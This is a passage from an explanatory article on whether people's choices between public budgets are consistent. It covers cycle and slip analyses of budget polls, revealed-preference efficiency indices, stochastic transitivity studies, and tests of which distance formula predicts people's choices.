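| All blends | 552 of 684 (81%) |

Amster and colleagues say this is because blends closer to the extremes are easier to tell apart. This is plausible, since a participant choosing where to put 17 has less at stake than one choosing where to put 52. But we would also expect this result from people like the one who feared ruining the health service. They choose between extreme budgets to avoid disaster, and rely on smaller considerations only when the budgets are near their ideal. If difficulty were the main cause, cycles should also be most common in the group closest to the ideal, but the published results do not divide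 the cycles by group.

The one cycle that the researchers print, among [25, 50, 25], [42, 32, 26] and [25, 32, 43] as described earlier, comes from that group. Apart from rounding, the poll would produce these three blends for an ideal of [30, 40, 30] if the ideal made up three-quarters of each blend. Before rounding, the gaps from that ideal add up to 20 for [25, 50, 25] and 25 for each of the others. Someone who adds up gaps would therefore choose [25, 50, 25] over either of the others and have no preference between those two. Reversing the participant's choice of [25, 32, 43] over [25, 50, 25] would give exactly that pattern and remove the cycle. Reversing any one answer in a cycle of three turns it into a ranking, so a single cycle among twelve answers is weak evidence of disordered preferences.

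### Could slips alone explain the changes?

Amster and colleagues conclude that people are consistent locally, within each group, but less so globally, across groups. Part of this difference comes from how the scores are defined. If a person who ranks three budgets accidentally reverses one answer, a cycle appears only if that answer compared the best budget with the worst. Reversing either of the other two answers just swaps two adjacent budgets in the ranking. Two of the three possible single errors therefore preserve transitivity but break order consistency.

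We can work out how many cycles slips should produce. Suppose a person has one fixed ranking but reverses each answer by accident with probability e. An answer about blends will differ from the matching answer about extremes if exactly one of the two is a slip, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). A cycle appears if the person reverses only the comparison between best and worst, or reverses both of the others but not that one. The probability of this is

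e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

So the proportion of groups with cycles should be half the proportion of mismatched comparisons. This holds on average even if some people make mistakes more often than others.

In a breakdown covering 44 participants, 21.7% of the blended comparisons did not match. If simple random slips had caused these mismatches, about 11% of the groups should have contained a cycle, but only about 4% did. Such slips therefore can't account for most of the changes in ranking. Either people really did rank the budgets differently at different distances from their ideal, or they slipped mainly between budgets they valued almost equally, which swaps neighbours in a ranking and rarely creates cycles.

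Indifference is a particular worry in this poll because so many people have symmetrical ideals. Someone whose ideal is [40, 30, 30], and who judges a budget by adding up its gaps from that ideal, has no preference between the education budget B and the health budget C, or between their blends, apart from small effects of rounding. If they choose at random, all four of their answers about B and C will agree only one time in eight, even though their preferences are perfectly peak-linear. If many participants were indifferent in this way, agreement should be noticeably lower for the education–health pair than for the others, but the three pairs have similar agreement rates of 79%, 80% and 82%. Most people who gave education and health equal amounts in their ideal may still have had a favourite when forced to choose.

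### Choosing from a whole budget line

A choice between two budgets shows only which one the person prefers. Economists often learn more from each choice by giving a person a sum to spend on two things at stated prices and letting her choose any combination that uses up the sum. By choosing one combination, she turns down all the others she could have afforded.

Suppose an official has 100 to spend on education and health. In round 1, a unit of education costs 1 and a unit of health costs 2, and she chooses 20 units of education and 40 of health. In round 2, the prices are swapped, and she chooses 40 units of education and 20 of health.

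| | Cost of 20 education, 40 health | Cost of 40 education, 20 health |
|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 20 + 80 = 100 (chosen) | 40 + 40 = 80 |
| Round 2 | 40 + 40 = 80 | 80 + 20 = 100 (chosen) |

In each round she could have bought the combination she chose in the other round and had 20 left over. If more of either service is always better, her first choice implies that she prefers 20 and 40 to 40 and 20, and her second implies the reverse. This violates the *generalized axiom of revealed preference* (GARP), which says that if a person's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that x is at least as good as y, she never chooses y when x would have cost less. Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite set of choices satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function could have produced it.

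Afriat also proposed an *efficiency index*, which measures how serious the violations are by how far we would have to shrink all the person's budgets to remove the contradictions. In the example, the rejected combination cost 80% of the budget each time. If we count only alternatives she could have bought for less than 80% of her money, neither choice contradicts the other, so her index is 0.80. A person with no violations has an index of 1. Unlike a count of cycles, the index distinguishes small mistakes from expensive ones.

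In *The Policy Preferences of Senior Civil Servants*, Naseer, Mehmood and colleagues (2025) gave this kind of task to high-ranking officials in Pakistan who were attending training courses required for promotion. Each official chose two top priorities from a list of nine, such as education, health, and law and order, and then divided hypothetical money between them in ten rounds. In each round, the computer drew a new budget line at random, and the official clicked on a point along it. The instructions attributed the price differences to how efficiently the two departments worked. Of 1,371 officials invited, 929 completed at least eight rounds.

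To find out how demanding the test was, the researchers also simulated people who choose points on the lines at random.

| Efficiency index | Officials | Simulated random choices |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.981 | 0.906 |
| Median | 1.000 | 0.945 |
| 25th percentile | 0.993 | 0.854 |
| 10th percentile | 0.934 | 0.750 |
| 5th percentile | 0.883 | 0.677 |

These figures come from the paper's table; the mean and median for the random choices are swapped in its text. More than half of the officials had no violations, but neither did at least a quarter of the simulated random choosers, so this is weaker evidence of consistency than it seems. The lower percentiles are better evidence, because one random chooser in ten scored 0.750 or less, while fewer than one official in twenty scored below 0.88.

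The paper's appendix reports that only 6.7% of random choosers were perfectly consistent over ten rounds and only a third scored above 0.9, which contradicts a median of 0.945 for random choosers. If the appendix is right, the officials' results are more impressive than the table suggests. The officials did better than chance in either case, but Naseer and colleagues warn that ten rounds may be too few to detect people who aren't maximising anything.

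They also tested whether one family of formulas could explain the choices. The family ranges from treating two priorities as interchangeable to requiring fixed proportions of each. Under this stricter standard, the officials' median index fell from 1 to 0.930. Simulated people who satisfied GARP perfectly but followed no particular formula had a median of 0.815, so the officials' choices came fairly close to a simple formula. About 81% of the officials treated their priorities more as complements than as substitutes, meaning they accepted a smaller total to fund both.

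These scores don't show that Pakistani officials are more consistent than Israeli panel members. The officials compared only two priorities, which they had picked themselves. With two priorities, every violation of GARP includes two choices that directly contradict each other, as in the example above, so a contradiction that takes three choices to show up can't occur on its own. The scores also measure different things. An efficiency index of 0.98 means that a person's violations would disappear if we shrank every budget by 2%. It doesn't measure the share of her answers that were consistent.

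### When more is not always better

Afriat's test assumes that people always want more. This makes sense for officials buying units of education and health, but not for someone with an ideal budget, who thinks 60 for defence is worse than 40. Seror (2026), in *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point*, adapts the test to people who don't want to go beyond their ideal.

Seror surveyed 469 people in France just after the European Parliament election of June 2024. They rated two statements from 0 to 10, one saying that policies should support disadvantaged groups and the other that policies should support groups that contribute to the economy. After rating both freely, they rated both again 19 times under constraints that usually ruled out their original answers. Each constraint gave each rating a weight, or "price", and fixed the weighted sum of the two. Respondents used linked sliders,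 so changing one rating automatically changed the other.

Suppose someone's free answers are 7 and 6. If both prices are 1 and costs start from zero, the method sets the total 4 below her ideal of 13, so her new answers must add up to 9. In another round, costs may start from the top of both scales, so that each point below 10 costs 1. Her original answers would then cost 3 + 4 = 7, and the method again subtracts 4. That leaves her 3 points below the maximum of 20, so her new answers must add up to 17, which is above her ideal. Other rounds start from zero on one scale and 10 on the other, which forces the two ratings to rise or fall together.

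Each choice limits where her true ideal could be. Suppose she answers 5 and 4 when the total must be 9. Her ideal could be 7 and 6, because with the total fixed, raising one rating toward the ideal would lower the other away from it. It could not be 7 and 3, because she could then have answered 6 and 3, which is closer on both ratings. Multi-dimensional single-peaked preferences use the same reasoning, but Seror uses it to find the ideal instead of assuming the stated one is correct. For each possible ideal, the method discards the rounds that point in the wrong direction and then checks the rest for the kind of contradiction that GARP forbids.

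Afriat's index is hard to apply here because it shrinks every budget towards zero. The budgets in this setting start from four different corners, and a smaller budget may be closer to the ideal or farther from it. Seror instead uses an index that Houtman and Maks proposed in 1985, the largest share of rounds that can all be consistent with a single ideal. The average was 0.82, or between 15 and 16 of the 19 rounds.

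It's hard to tell how good an average of 0.82 is. Seror simulated 100 sets of random answers for each respondent's constraints, and none was perfectly consistent, but neither was the average respondent, and we don't know how far below 1 the random answers fell. Even random answers will score above zero, because the index uses the most favourable ideal and discards the most awkward rounds. A distribution of the random scores, like the one Naseer and colleagues provide, would make the average easier to interpret.

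The method narrows down people's ideals considerably. For the median respondent, the ideals that fit the largest number of rounds covered less than 1% of the possible answers. But for 162 respondents, or 35%, these ideals fell into two or more separate regions, because ideals in different regions fit the same number of rounds but not the same set of rounds. These respondents' choices do not identify a single ideal, even approximately. The budget polls could not reveal this, because they score every answer against the ideal that the participant typed at the start.

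### Consistency through a preference for the status quo

*Individuals, Institutions, and Public Preferences over Public Finance* (Hansen, 1998) examined whether ordinary Americans have complete and consistent preferences over taxes, spending and deficits. These three quantities constrain each other much as shares of a fixed budget do, since a government that spends more must tax or borrow more. The study used a 1995 pilot survey by the American National Election Study, which included 12 items asking people to trade off programmes, taxes and the deficit. Hansen found public opinion "remarkably well structured" and strongly in favour of keeping existing policy.

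People's preference for existing policy may help explain why their choices are well structured. Suppose a person is offered higher taxes to pay for more services, then fewer services to pay for lower taxes, and then more borrowing to pay for more services or lower taxes. If she rejects every change, her answers contain no cycle, because they fit any ranking that puts the current budget first. For the same reason, they don't show how she ranks the alternatives.

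Participants in the Israeli poll with three extreme budgets lacked this easy way to be consistent, because neither the current budget nor their ideal was among the options, except by coincidence or in an attention check. In all the other questions, they had to rank budgets they would not have chosen, and most of them changed their ranking.

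## Telling careless answers and slips from real inconsistency

A participant whose ranking changes partway through a poll may have clicked without reading or misread one option, or she may really rank budgets differently when they are close to her ideal. Her answers would look the same in all three cases. Amster and colleagues try to remove careless participants before analysing the data, and then ask how many of the remaining inconsistencies ordinary mistakes could explain.

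### What the attention checks remove

Each poll includes two *attention checks*, pairs in which one option is the ideal budget that the participant has just typed. The researchers drop anyone who doesn't choose the ideal both times. They also drop anyone who always picks the first option or always picks the second, since the software shuffles the order of the options. If people fail the checks, the panel company pays them less and bars them from later polls.

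The first check is very easy. In the researchers' screenshot, the participant's ideal of [40, 20, 40] appears at the top of the page, and the first pair, directly below it, offers that same allocation and [40, 10, 50]. Even so, about 45% of the people who failed the checks failed this one.

The checks removed 886 responses to polls with three issues (31.1%), 691 with four (43.4%) and 346 with five (47.7%). Amster and colleagues attribute the rising percentages to the greater mental effort of comparing more amounts. The overall exclusion rate is 37%, but the paper's abstract gives different totals, which imply 48%.

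Each check also tests consistency, because anyone with star-shaped preferences prefers her ideal budget to every other. The people who remain after the checks have therefore already made two choices that fit the theory. A person can also fail a check without being careless. If her typed ideal of [40, 20, 40] was only approximate, she might read the question properly and find that she prefers [40, 10, 50].

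We can put a limit on how much screening raises the results. In the three-issue poll on single-peaked pairs, 76% of the people who passed the checks chose the nearer budget every time. Suppose this poll lost 31.1% of its participants, the rate for three-issue polls overall, and that none of those lost would have chosen the nearer budget every time. The share among all participants would then be 52%. On the same assumptions, the share falls from 43% to 25% with four issues, and from 48% to 25% with five. The true figures without screening probably lie between these lower figures and the screened ones.

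Screening makes sense if we want to know what attentive people prefer. But a city that used these ballots would have to count everyone's votes, including those of the third to half of participants whom the checks remove.

### How well a coin-flipper would do

Some careless people pass the checks by luck. We can see how much they could affect the results by comparing the participants with someone who answers every question by flipping a coin.

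| Test | Chance that a coin-flipper passes | Participants who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Both attention checks | 25% | 69% with three issues |
| No cycle in one group of three budgets | 75% | – |
| No cycle in any of four groups | 32% | 91% |
| Same ranking in all four groups | 0.1% | about a third |
| At least nine of ten single-peaked pairs | 1.1% | 91% |
| All ten single-peaked pairs | 0.1% | 76% |

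The two 91% results therefore differ greatly in how easily they could arise by chance. Someone choosing at random has a good chance of avoiding cycles but almost no chance of choosing the nearer budget nine times out of ten.

Someone who answers by flipping a coin has a one-in-four chance of passing the attention checks. If only coin-flippers failed the checks, then in the three-issue polls, where 31.1% of participants failed, another 10.4% flipped coins and passed. They would make up 15% of the participants who remained. That share would be 26% with four issues and 30% with five.

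If 15% of the 76 people in the transitivity poll (about eleven) chose at random and everyone else was perfectly transitive, we would expect about eight people to produce a cycle. Seven did, leaving 91% of the sample without one. Random answers could therefore explain all the cycles in this poll, even if no attentive participant had cyclical preferences.

But 15% is probably too high, because some people must have failed the checks for other reasons. Among coin-flippers who fail at least one check, two-thirds fail the first, but only 45% of the participants who failed did so on the first check. The rest passed it and then failed the second, and some of them may have lost concentration or changed their minds about their ideal. If we assume that coin-flippers account for all the failures on the first check but not all those on the second, they make up about 10% of the people who remained in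 three-issue polls.

The scores on single-peaked pairs point to a similar figure. Eight of the 87 people in the three-issue poll scored below 90%, averaging about 55%. Almost all coin-flippers would be in this group, so they can't have been much more than 9% of the sample. With four issues, a share of 26% would mean about eight coin-flippers among the 30 participants. About five of them should have scored 50% or less, but nobody scored that low.

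If 10% of participants were coin-flippers instead of 15%, we would expect about five people with cycles in the transitivity poll. The difference between five and seven could easily be due to chance. But coin-flippers are too few to explain the changes of ranking, because about two-thirds of participants changed their ranking at least once.

### Slips, and noise between similar options

Attentive people also make mistakes, and there are two common ways to model these mistakes. In the *trembling-hand* model, named after an idea Reinhard Selten introduced in game theory in 1975, every answer has the same small chance of being a slip, however different the options are. In the other model, mistakes become more common as the options get closer, as they do when people judge which of two weights is heavier.

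Louis Thurstone proposed a model of this second kind in 1927. Each option has a true value to the person, but whenever she considers it, she perceives a value that is somewhat too high or too low. She then picks the option that seems better at that moment. Kingsley (2006), in *Preference Uncertainty, Preference Refinement and Paired Comparison Choice Experiments*, gives the probability that she chooses r over c as

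Φ((α_r − α_c)/(√2 σ)).

Here α_r and α_c are the true values, σ is the typical size of the error in each perceived value, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the result into a probability. She chooses the better option 76% of the time when the true values differ by σ, and 98% of the time when they differ by 3σ.

The trembling-hand model predicts mistakes spread evenly over the questions, while the noisy-perception model predicts mistakes concentrated on the closest pairs. To compare the models, Amster and colleagues recalculated how many people were consistent under two more lenient rules. The first allows a single inconsistent answer anywhere in the poll. The second allows any number, but only between similar options. They measured similarity by dividing the distance between the two options by the distance from the ideal to the farther option, and the most lenient version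 of the rule allows mistakes when the result is 20% or less.

| Allowance | Blends (84 people) | Single-peaked pairs (87 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 consistent (48%) | 66 consistent (76%) |
| One slip on any question | 63 (75%) | 79 (91%) |
| Any mistakes between options within 20% | 50 (60%) | 69 (79%) |

Because the second allowance helps so few people, the researchers conclude that accidental slips ("trembling hands") are the more natural explanation. On single-peaked pairs, the allowance helps nobody at thresholds of 5% and 10%, one person at 15% and two more at 20%.

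This comparison favours trembling hands because the trembling-hand allowance covers far more questions than the similarity allowance. For an exact blend, the researchers' measure of similarity is λ, the ideal's share of the blend. A threshold of 20% therefore covers only two of the ten questions, those with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.2. If mistakes were spread evenly, about a fifth of the 23 people who made exactly one mistake, or between four and five people, would have made it on one of those two questions. The similarity allowance made ten people consistent, so mistakes on blends were more concentrated on similar options than the trembling-hand model predicts.

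Rounding might be the reason, since it could have made the two options identical in some of the λ = 0.1 questions. Identical options have a distance of zero, so a choice between them would not count as inconsistent even at a 5% threshold. Results for lower thresholds would therefore help settle this.

A few careless participants and rare slips by the rest are enough to explain the results on single-peaked pairs, without anyone actually preferring the farther budget. Eight people scored close to chance. The other 79 made 13 mistakes in 790 answers, a slip rate of 1.6%. If they all slipped at that rate, we would expect 67 perfect records and 11 people with one mistake, and we observed 66 and 13. Some of this agreement is built in, because we chose these 79 people for their high scores.

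The same explanation fails for blends. Eighty people scored at least 60%, and they made 71 mistakes in 800 answers, or about 9%. If they had all slipped at this rate, about 31 would have had perfect records and fewer than one would have made four mistakes. In fact, 40 had perfect records and four made four mistakes. Participants must have differed, but we can't tell how. Some may have been less careful, while others may have had a reason to reject certain blends, like the person who thought a new hospital needed at least 25 for health. Researchers would have to ask each person the same questions more than once to separate these explanations.

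### Stable cycles and changes of mind

When someone answers the same question many times, we can estimate P(A, B), the probability that she chooses A over B. Her choices satisfy *weak stochastic transitivity* if, whenever P(A, B) and P(B, C) are both at least one half, P(A, C) is too. They satisfy *strong stochastic transitivity* if, under the same condition, P(A, C) is at least as large as the larger of the other two. If she chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 60% of the time, the weak condition requires her to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, and the strong condition at least 70%.

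A person whose perception is noisy in the way Thurstone described, with the same σ for every option, satisfies both conditions, even if her answers occasionally form a cycle. A violation would mean that she tends to choose A over B, B over C and C over A, however many times we ask.

A simple rule can produce this pattern. Suppose a voter wants strong defence but ignores differences in defence smaller than 10, and in those cases chooses the budget with more for health. In the budgets below, defence is the first number and health is the last. She chooses [44, 30, 26] over [50, 30, 20], and [38, 30, 32] over [44, 30, 26], because defence differs by only 6 in each pair. But she chooses [50, 30, 20] over [38, 30, 32], because there the difference in defence is 12. Because she is following a rule, she would give the same three answers if asked again.

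Amos Tversky reported in 1969 that some people have stable cycles of this kind. He used gambles in which the chance of winning rose in small steps as the prize fell. Psychologists have argued about his evidence ever since. Iverson and Falmagne objected in 1985 that his statistical tests didn't properly allow for people having different preference orders. Michel Regenwetter, Jason Dana and Clintin Davis-Stober later argued that he tested the wrong condition, weak stochastic transitivity.

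Their objection is that a person can violate it without ever having cyclical preferences. Suppose her ranking is A > B > C a third of the time, B > C > A a third of the time and C > A > B the rest of the time. She then chooses A over B, B over C and C over A two-thirds of the time each. She violates weak stochastic transitivity, although she has a proper ranking at every moment. Regenwetter and colleagues therefore also test the *triangle inequality*, which holds for any mixture of rankings:

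0 ≤ P(A, B) + P(B, C) − P(A, C) ≤ 1.

In the example, the sum is 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1, so she passes. They concluded that mixtures of transitive rankings could account for the choices that had seemed cyclic.

But passing the triangle inequality doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive. Suppose someone's preferences are always cyclical, but the cycle runs in one direction on half the occasions and in the other direction on the rest. She chooses each option half the time in every pair, so she satisfies both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity. We can detect her cycles only by comparing the answers she gives on the same occasion.

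In *Testing transitivity of preferences using linked designs*, Birnbaum and Bahra (2012) asked 136 California undergraduates to choose between gambles in two 90-minute sessions, a week apart. They designed three sets of five gambles so that a person who ignored small differences in one set should choose predictably in the others. Each block of questions on a set included all ten pairs twice, with the options' positions swapped, and many participants completed ten or more blocks.

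The repetition helps separate slips from changes of mind. The *true-and-error model* assumes that a person's true preferences stay the same within a block but may change between blocks. As before, if she slips with probability e, two answers within a block that should match will differ with probability 2e(1 − e). In the first experiment, people gave matching answers 86% of the time within a block, which implies a slip rate of about 8% if all the questions were equally difficult. Agreement between blocks was lower, at 80%, so some people's preferences probably changed.

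Ten of the 51 people in the first experiment gave perfectly consistent answers in each of two blocks, but all twenty answers in one block were the opposite of those in the other. One participant ended the first day with 60 answers that fitted three complete rankings, then reversed all 60 in a block a week later. If each answer were like an independent draw from an unchanging distribution, as Regenwetter and colleagues had assumed, a complete reversal of twenty answers should happen less than once in a million comparisons of blocks, but Birnbaum and Bahra counted 410 across their three experiments.

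Stable cycles, by contrast, were very rare. The researchers looked at each person's most common pattern of answers in each set of gambles and kept the 333 patterns that were the same whichever position the options were in. Only seven of these, from six people, were cyclical. In the third experiment, the researchers mixed the sets of gambles together to make it harder for people to remember their earlier answers. Agreement within a block fell to 77%, which implies a slip rate of about 13%, but cyclical patterns remained rare.

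A few of the cycles seem real. One participant gave exactly the same cyclical pattern in 20 of 30 presentations, which is very unlikely for someone who has a transitive ranking and makes occasional slips. But that person's answers to another set of gambles didn't fit the simple rule that would explain the cycle. Only one of the 136 participants had cycles in two sets of gambles that such a rule could explain together, and that person's choices contradicted another of the rule's predictions.

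Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani have since used response times to look for real cycles. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so the speed of their answers helps show whether noise could have produced a cycle.

Participants in the budget polls answered each question only once, so the polls can't help settle this debate. They also had only a few minutes to change their minds, unlike people who came back a week later, so we shouldn't assume that complete reversals are as common in the polls. Repeating the twelve questions with the options swapped would let us estimate how often each participant slips. We could then check whether someone who ranked the extreme budgets one way and the blends another did so reliably.

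### Retesting choices about public goods

Economists have done something similar with goods closer to public budgets. Peterson and Brown (1998), in *Economic valuation by the method of paired comparison*, tested transitivity by asking people to choose between goods and sums of money. As Kingsley describes the experiment, the participants were students at Colorado State University, and he analysed the answers of 327 of them. The ten goods included private ones, such as a $15 restaurant meal and a $500 airline certificate, and public ones, such as a wildlife refuge and cleaner air and water in the city. Each student compared every good with every other good and with each of eleven sums of money, from $1 to $700, making 155 choices.

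To find inconsistent choices, the researchers ranked the 21 items by how often the student had chosen each one, and flagged the choices that went against this ranking. The computer then repeated all the flagged choices and ten of the others, with no notice that a new part had begun. The percentages below come from the counts Kingsley reports.

| Type of choice | Share flagged as inconsistent | Flagged choices reversed on retest | Other choices reversed on retest |
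|---|---|---|---|
| Two public goods | 7.5% | 59% | 10% |
| Public good or money | 6.9% | 65% | 9% |
| Two private goods | 7.8% | 62% | 11% |
| Private good or money | 6.4% | 56% | 8% |
| Public good or private good | 9.5% | 61% | 9% |
| All choices | 7.3% | 61% | 9% |

When asked again, the students reversed 61% of the flagged choices, compared with 9% of their other choices. They should have repeated most of the flagged choices if they had made them deliberately, and reversed only about half if they had been indifferent and picked at random. Most of the flagged choices therefore look like mistakes.

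The 39% of flagged choices that students repeated aren't necessarily evidence of cyclical preferences, because the method can flag the wrong choice in a cycle. Simulations suggest that only about 72% of flagged choices were inconsistent with the person's preferences. Students should have repeated nearly all of the other 28%. If they reversed those at the same 9% rate as unflagged choices, those repeats account for about 25 of the 39 percentage points. That leaves about 13% of the flagged choices, or 1% of all choices, as possible cases of stable inconsistency, and some of those must be the same slip made twice. Peterson and Brown concluded that the data support transitivity.

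Kingsley also found that inconsistent choices became less common as the students made more choices, and were more common between goods of similar value. His estimates imply the following approximate probabilities of an inconsistent choice when neither option is a public good. The gap is how many more times the student chose one item than the other.

| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 28% | 7% |
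| Last choice | 19% | 4% |

Thurstone's model predicts this pattern, which is evidence against a constant slip rate. But the effect of the gap is partly an artefact, because when a student chooses the item she usually rejects, that choice brings the two counts closer together. A better test would estimate the values of the goods from other choices.

The effect of practice doesn't have this problem, since the computer presented the pairs in random order. Brown, Kingsley and colleagues (2008), in *Reliability of individual valuations of public and private goods*, found the same improvement in a large set of such choices. People answered faster as they went on, so taking more time doesn't explain the improvement. Choices about public goods were slightly less reliable than choices about private ones. Kingsley and Brown (2010), in *Preference uncertainty, preference learning, and paired comparison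 experiments*, interpret the improvement as people learning their own preferences.

Most of this learning may happen early. In Kingsley's model, the spread in how people value a public good is 370 + 334/j dollars at the jth choice. It falls from about $700 at the first choice to about $400 at the tenth, but only to $372 by the last. After examining the data in groups, Kingsley chose a formula that levels off, so we shouldn't rely on the exact timing. But if the formula is roughly right, a budget poll with ten or twelve questions ends just as participants are getting used to the task. A few practice questions might make their answers noticeably more consistent.

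### Letting people correct themselves

A retest shows whether people repeat a choice, but not whether they think it was a mistake. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, studied this with 110 people, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first showed participants several rules for choosing between lotteries, which they represented with coloured circles. One of the rules was transitivity. If a participant accepted it and then chose A over B and B over C, the experimenters could pick A over C for her and pay her based on that choice.

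About 83% of participants accepted transitivity. To check that they weren't just agreeing with everything, the researchers also offered a reversed version, under which someone who chose A over B and B over C would get C instead of A. Only 11% accepted it. The participants then chose between lotteries that earlier researchers had used to produce violations, and 43% of those who had accepted transitivity violated it.

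Nielsen and Rehbeck showed each participant any rule she had accepted beside the choices of hers that broke it. She could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was. Across six rules, including transitivity, participants changed their choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, dropped the rule in 13%, and left the inconsistency in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck treat the original choices in the 47% as mistakes by the participants' own standards.

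People may also change an answer simply because someone has pointed out a conflict, and the reversed rules give an idea of how often this happens. In *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026), people who had accepted a reversed rule and then broken it changed their choices to fit it in 25 of 124 cases (20%). So perhaps a fifth of people will change their choices to fit almost any rule they have accepted. The rate for the sensible rules was about 27 percentage points higher.

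Bayle and colleagues reanalysed the data one rule at a time, with tests that allow for the same person appearing more than once. They found a clear difference between the sensible rule and its reverse for only two of the six, transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Under the second rule, if you choose A from A, B and C, you should also choose A when C is unavailable. They confirmed the result for this rule in a new online experiment with 451 people, although the effect was smaller. They didn't repeat the test for transitivity because so few people accept its reverse and then break it. The original result for transitivity therefore depends on a very small comparison group.

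Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not recognise violations of the more complicated rules even when someone points them out. If so, a person who leaves an inconsistency in place doesn't always endorse it. She may not see the problem, or may not think it is worth her time to fix.

A budget poll could easily use this procedure. The participant whose answers formed a cycle among [25, 50, 25], [42, 32, 26] and [25, 32, 43] could see all three answers on one screen and be invited to change any or none of them. If they changed one, we would learn which answer they considered a mistake. If they kept all three, asking why might reveal a rule like that of the voter who ignores small differences in defence.

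## Which distance measure predicts choices between budgets

Someone whose choices never form a cycle, and who always prefers budgets closer to her ideal, could still be using any of many formulas to measure that distance. Amster and colleagues tested five formulas by showing people pairs of budgets for which two of the formulas predict different choices.

### Five formulas

In each formula, p_j is the person's ideal amount for issue j, and q_j is the amount in the budget she is judging.

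- The *ℓ1 distance*, Σ|p_j − q_j|, is the total gap from earlier examples. An extra point of deviation counts the same whether the gap is already large or small.
- The *ℓ2 distance*, √Σ(p_j − q_j)², is ordinary straight-line distance, also called Euclidean. Because it squares the gaps, one large gap counts for more than several small ones with the same total.
- *Leontief utility*, min(q_j/p_j), is the smallest fraction of its ideal amount that any issue gets. Changes to the other issues make no difference unless one of them becomes the worst-funded.
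- The *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, Σ p_j ln(p_j/q_j), comes from information theory. It grows without limit as the funding for any issue approaches zero.
- *Cosine similarity*, Σ p_j q_j / (√Σp_j² × √Σq_j²), treats the two budgets as arrows and measures how closely they point in the same direction. It equals 1 when the budgets are identical.

A person prefers the budget with the lower ℓ1, ℓ2 or KL score, or the higher Leontief or cosine score. Suppose her ideal is [50, 30, 20] and she can have one of three other budgets:

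| Budget | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | Leontief | KL | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [41, 30, 29] | **18** | 12.73 | 0.82 | 0.0249 | 0.9789 |
| [43, 40, 17] | 20 | **12.57** | 0.85 | **0.0216** | **0.9791** |
| [43, 26, 31] | 22 | 13.64 | **0.86** | 0.0307 | 0.9754 |

The bold figures mark the best budget under each formula. If she adds up the gaps (ℓ1), she chooses [41, 30, 29]. If she looks at the worst-funded issue, she chooses [43, 26, 31], and her ranking is the reverse of the ℓ1 ranking. The other three formulas rank [43, 40, 17] first and [43, 26, 31] last, although the top two score almost the same under cosine similarity.

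KL ranks some other pairs differently from ℓ2 and cosine. For someone whose ideal is [40, 30, 30], [50, 45, 5] is better than [10, 45, 45] under ℓ1, ℓ2 and cosine. KL and Leontief rank them the other way, because [50, 45, 5] gives health only a sixth of its ideal amount, while [10, 45, 45] gives defence a quarter.

Some theorists use a sixth measure, ℓ∞, which is the largest single gap. With three issues, it ranks budgets in the same order as ℓ1. The surpluses and shortfalls must cancel out, so the largest gap equals the other two combined and is half the ℓ1 distance. With four or more issues, the two measures can rank budgets differently.

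### Finding pairs on which two formulas disagree

At first the researchers drew pairs of budgets at random and kept those on which two formulas disagreed. But the two budgets often had almost the same score, so even a faithful follower of one formula might not have cared which she got. They therefore wrote an algorithm that looks for the clearest disagreements:

1. List all the budgets in steps of 5, leaving out those that give any issue less than a set minimum.
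2. Rank the budgets under each formula, and rescale the ranks so that they run from 0 (worst) to 1 (best).
3. For each pair on which the formulas disagree, work out how far apart the two budgets are in each ranking. The pair's score is the smaller of these two gaps.
4. Show the participant the ten pairs with the highest scores.

Using the smaller gap means that a high-scoring pair is a clear choice under both formulas. For the ideal [40, 30, 30], the paper gives a score of 0.34 to the pair [55, 35, 10] and [20, 15, 65] when comparing ℓ1 with Leontief. We can reproduce this score by listing the 120 budgets that give every issue at least 10, and giving tied budgets their average rank. Under ℓ1, [55, 35, 10] is then 53 places above [20, 15, 65]. Under Leontief, it is 40.5 places below. The smaller gap is 40.5 out of a possible 119, or 0.34. (The paper prints the two Leontief values the wrong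 way round. They should be 0.33 for [55, 35, 10] and 0.5 for [20, 15, 65].)

These pairs are good for distinguishing two formulas, but they are not typical choices. If every issue gets some money, ℓ1, ℓ2 and KL agree on every single-peaked pair, so a poll that compares two of these formulas cannot include such pairs. In the three-issue poll on single-peaked pairs, people chose the nearer budget 94% of the time, and any of the three formulas would have predicted those choices. A formula can therefore do badly on the ten selected pairs and still predict most choices between randomly drawn budgets.

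### What people chose

The main results come from ten four-issue polls, each comparing a different pair of formulas. Nine polls had 60 to 68 participants each. The tenth, cosine against ℓ1, had 134 because the panel company recruited more people than the researchers requested. Of the 708 observations, 296 (42%) matched one of the poll's two formulas on all ten pairs of budgets. Someone flipping a coin would do this 0.2% of the time.

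The table shows how many people matched each formula perfectly. In each score, the left number is for the formula named first. The researchers also ran smaller polls with three and five issues.

| Formulas compared | Three issues | Four issues | Five issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine and KL | – | 11–10 (of 63) | – |
| Cosine and ℓ2 | 13–10 (of 32) | 25–14 (of 64) | – |
| Cosine and ℓ1 | 12–7 (of 31) | 51–11 (of 134) | – |
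| Cosine and Leontief | 15–0 (of 30) | 23–9 (of 62) | – |
| KL and ℓ2 | 1–0 (of 31) | 13–1 (of 60) | 4–1 (of 32) |
| KL and ℓ1 | 0–0 (of 31) | 13–1 (of 68) | 8–1 (of 32) |
| KL and Leontief | 9–0 (of 32) | 28–2 (of 63) | 10–0 (of 32) |
| ℓ2 and ℓ1 | 0–0 (of 31) | 22–2 (of 64) | 11–0 (of 31) |
| ℓ2 and Leontief | 8–0 (of 30) | 28–6 (of 62) | 10–3 (of 30) |
| ℓ1 and Leontief | 7–0 (of 32) | 22–4 (of 68) | 5–2 (of 30) |

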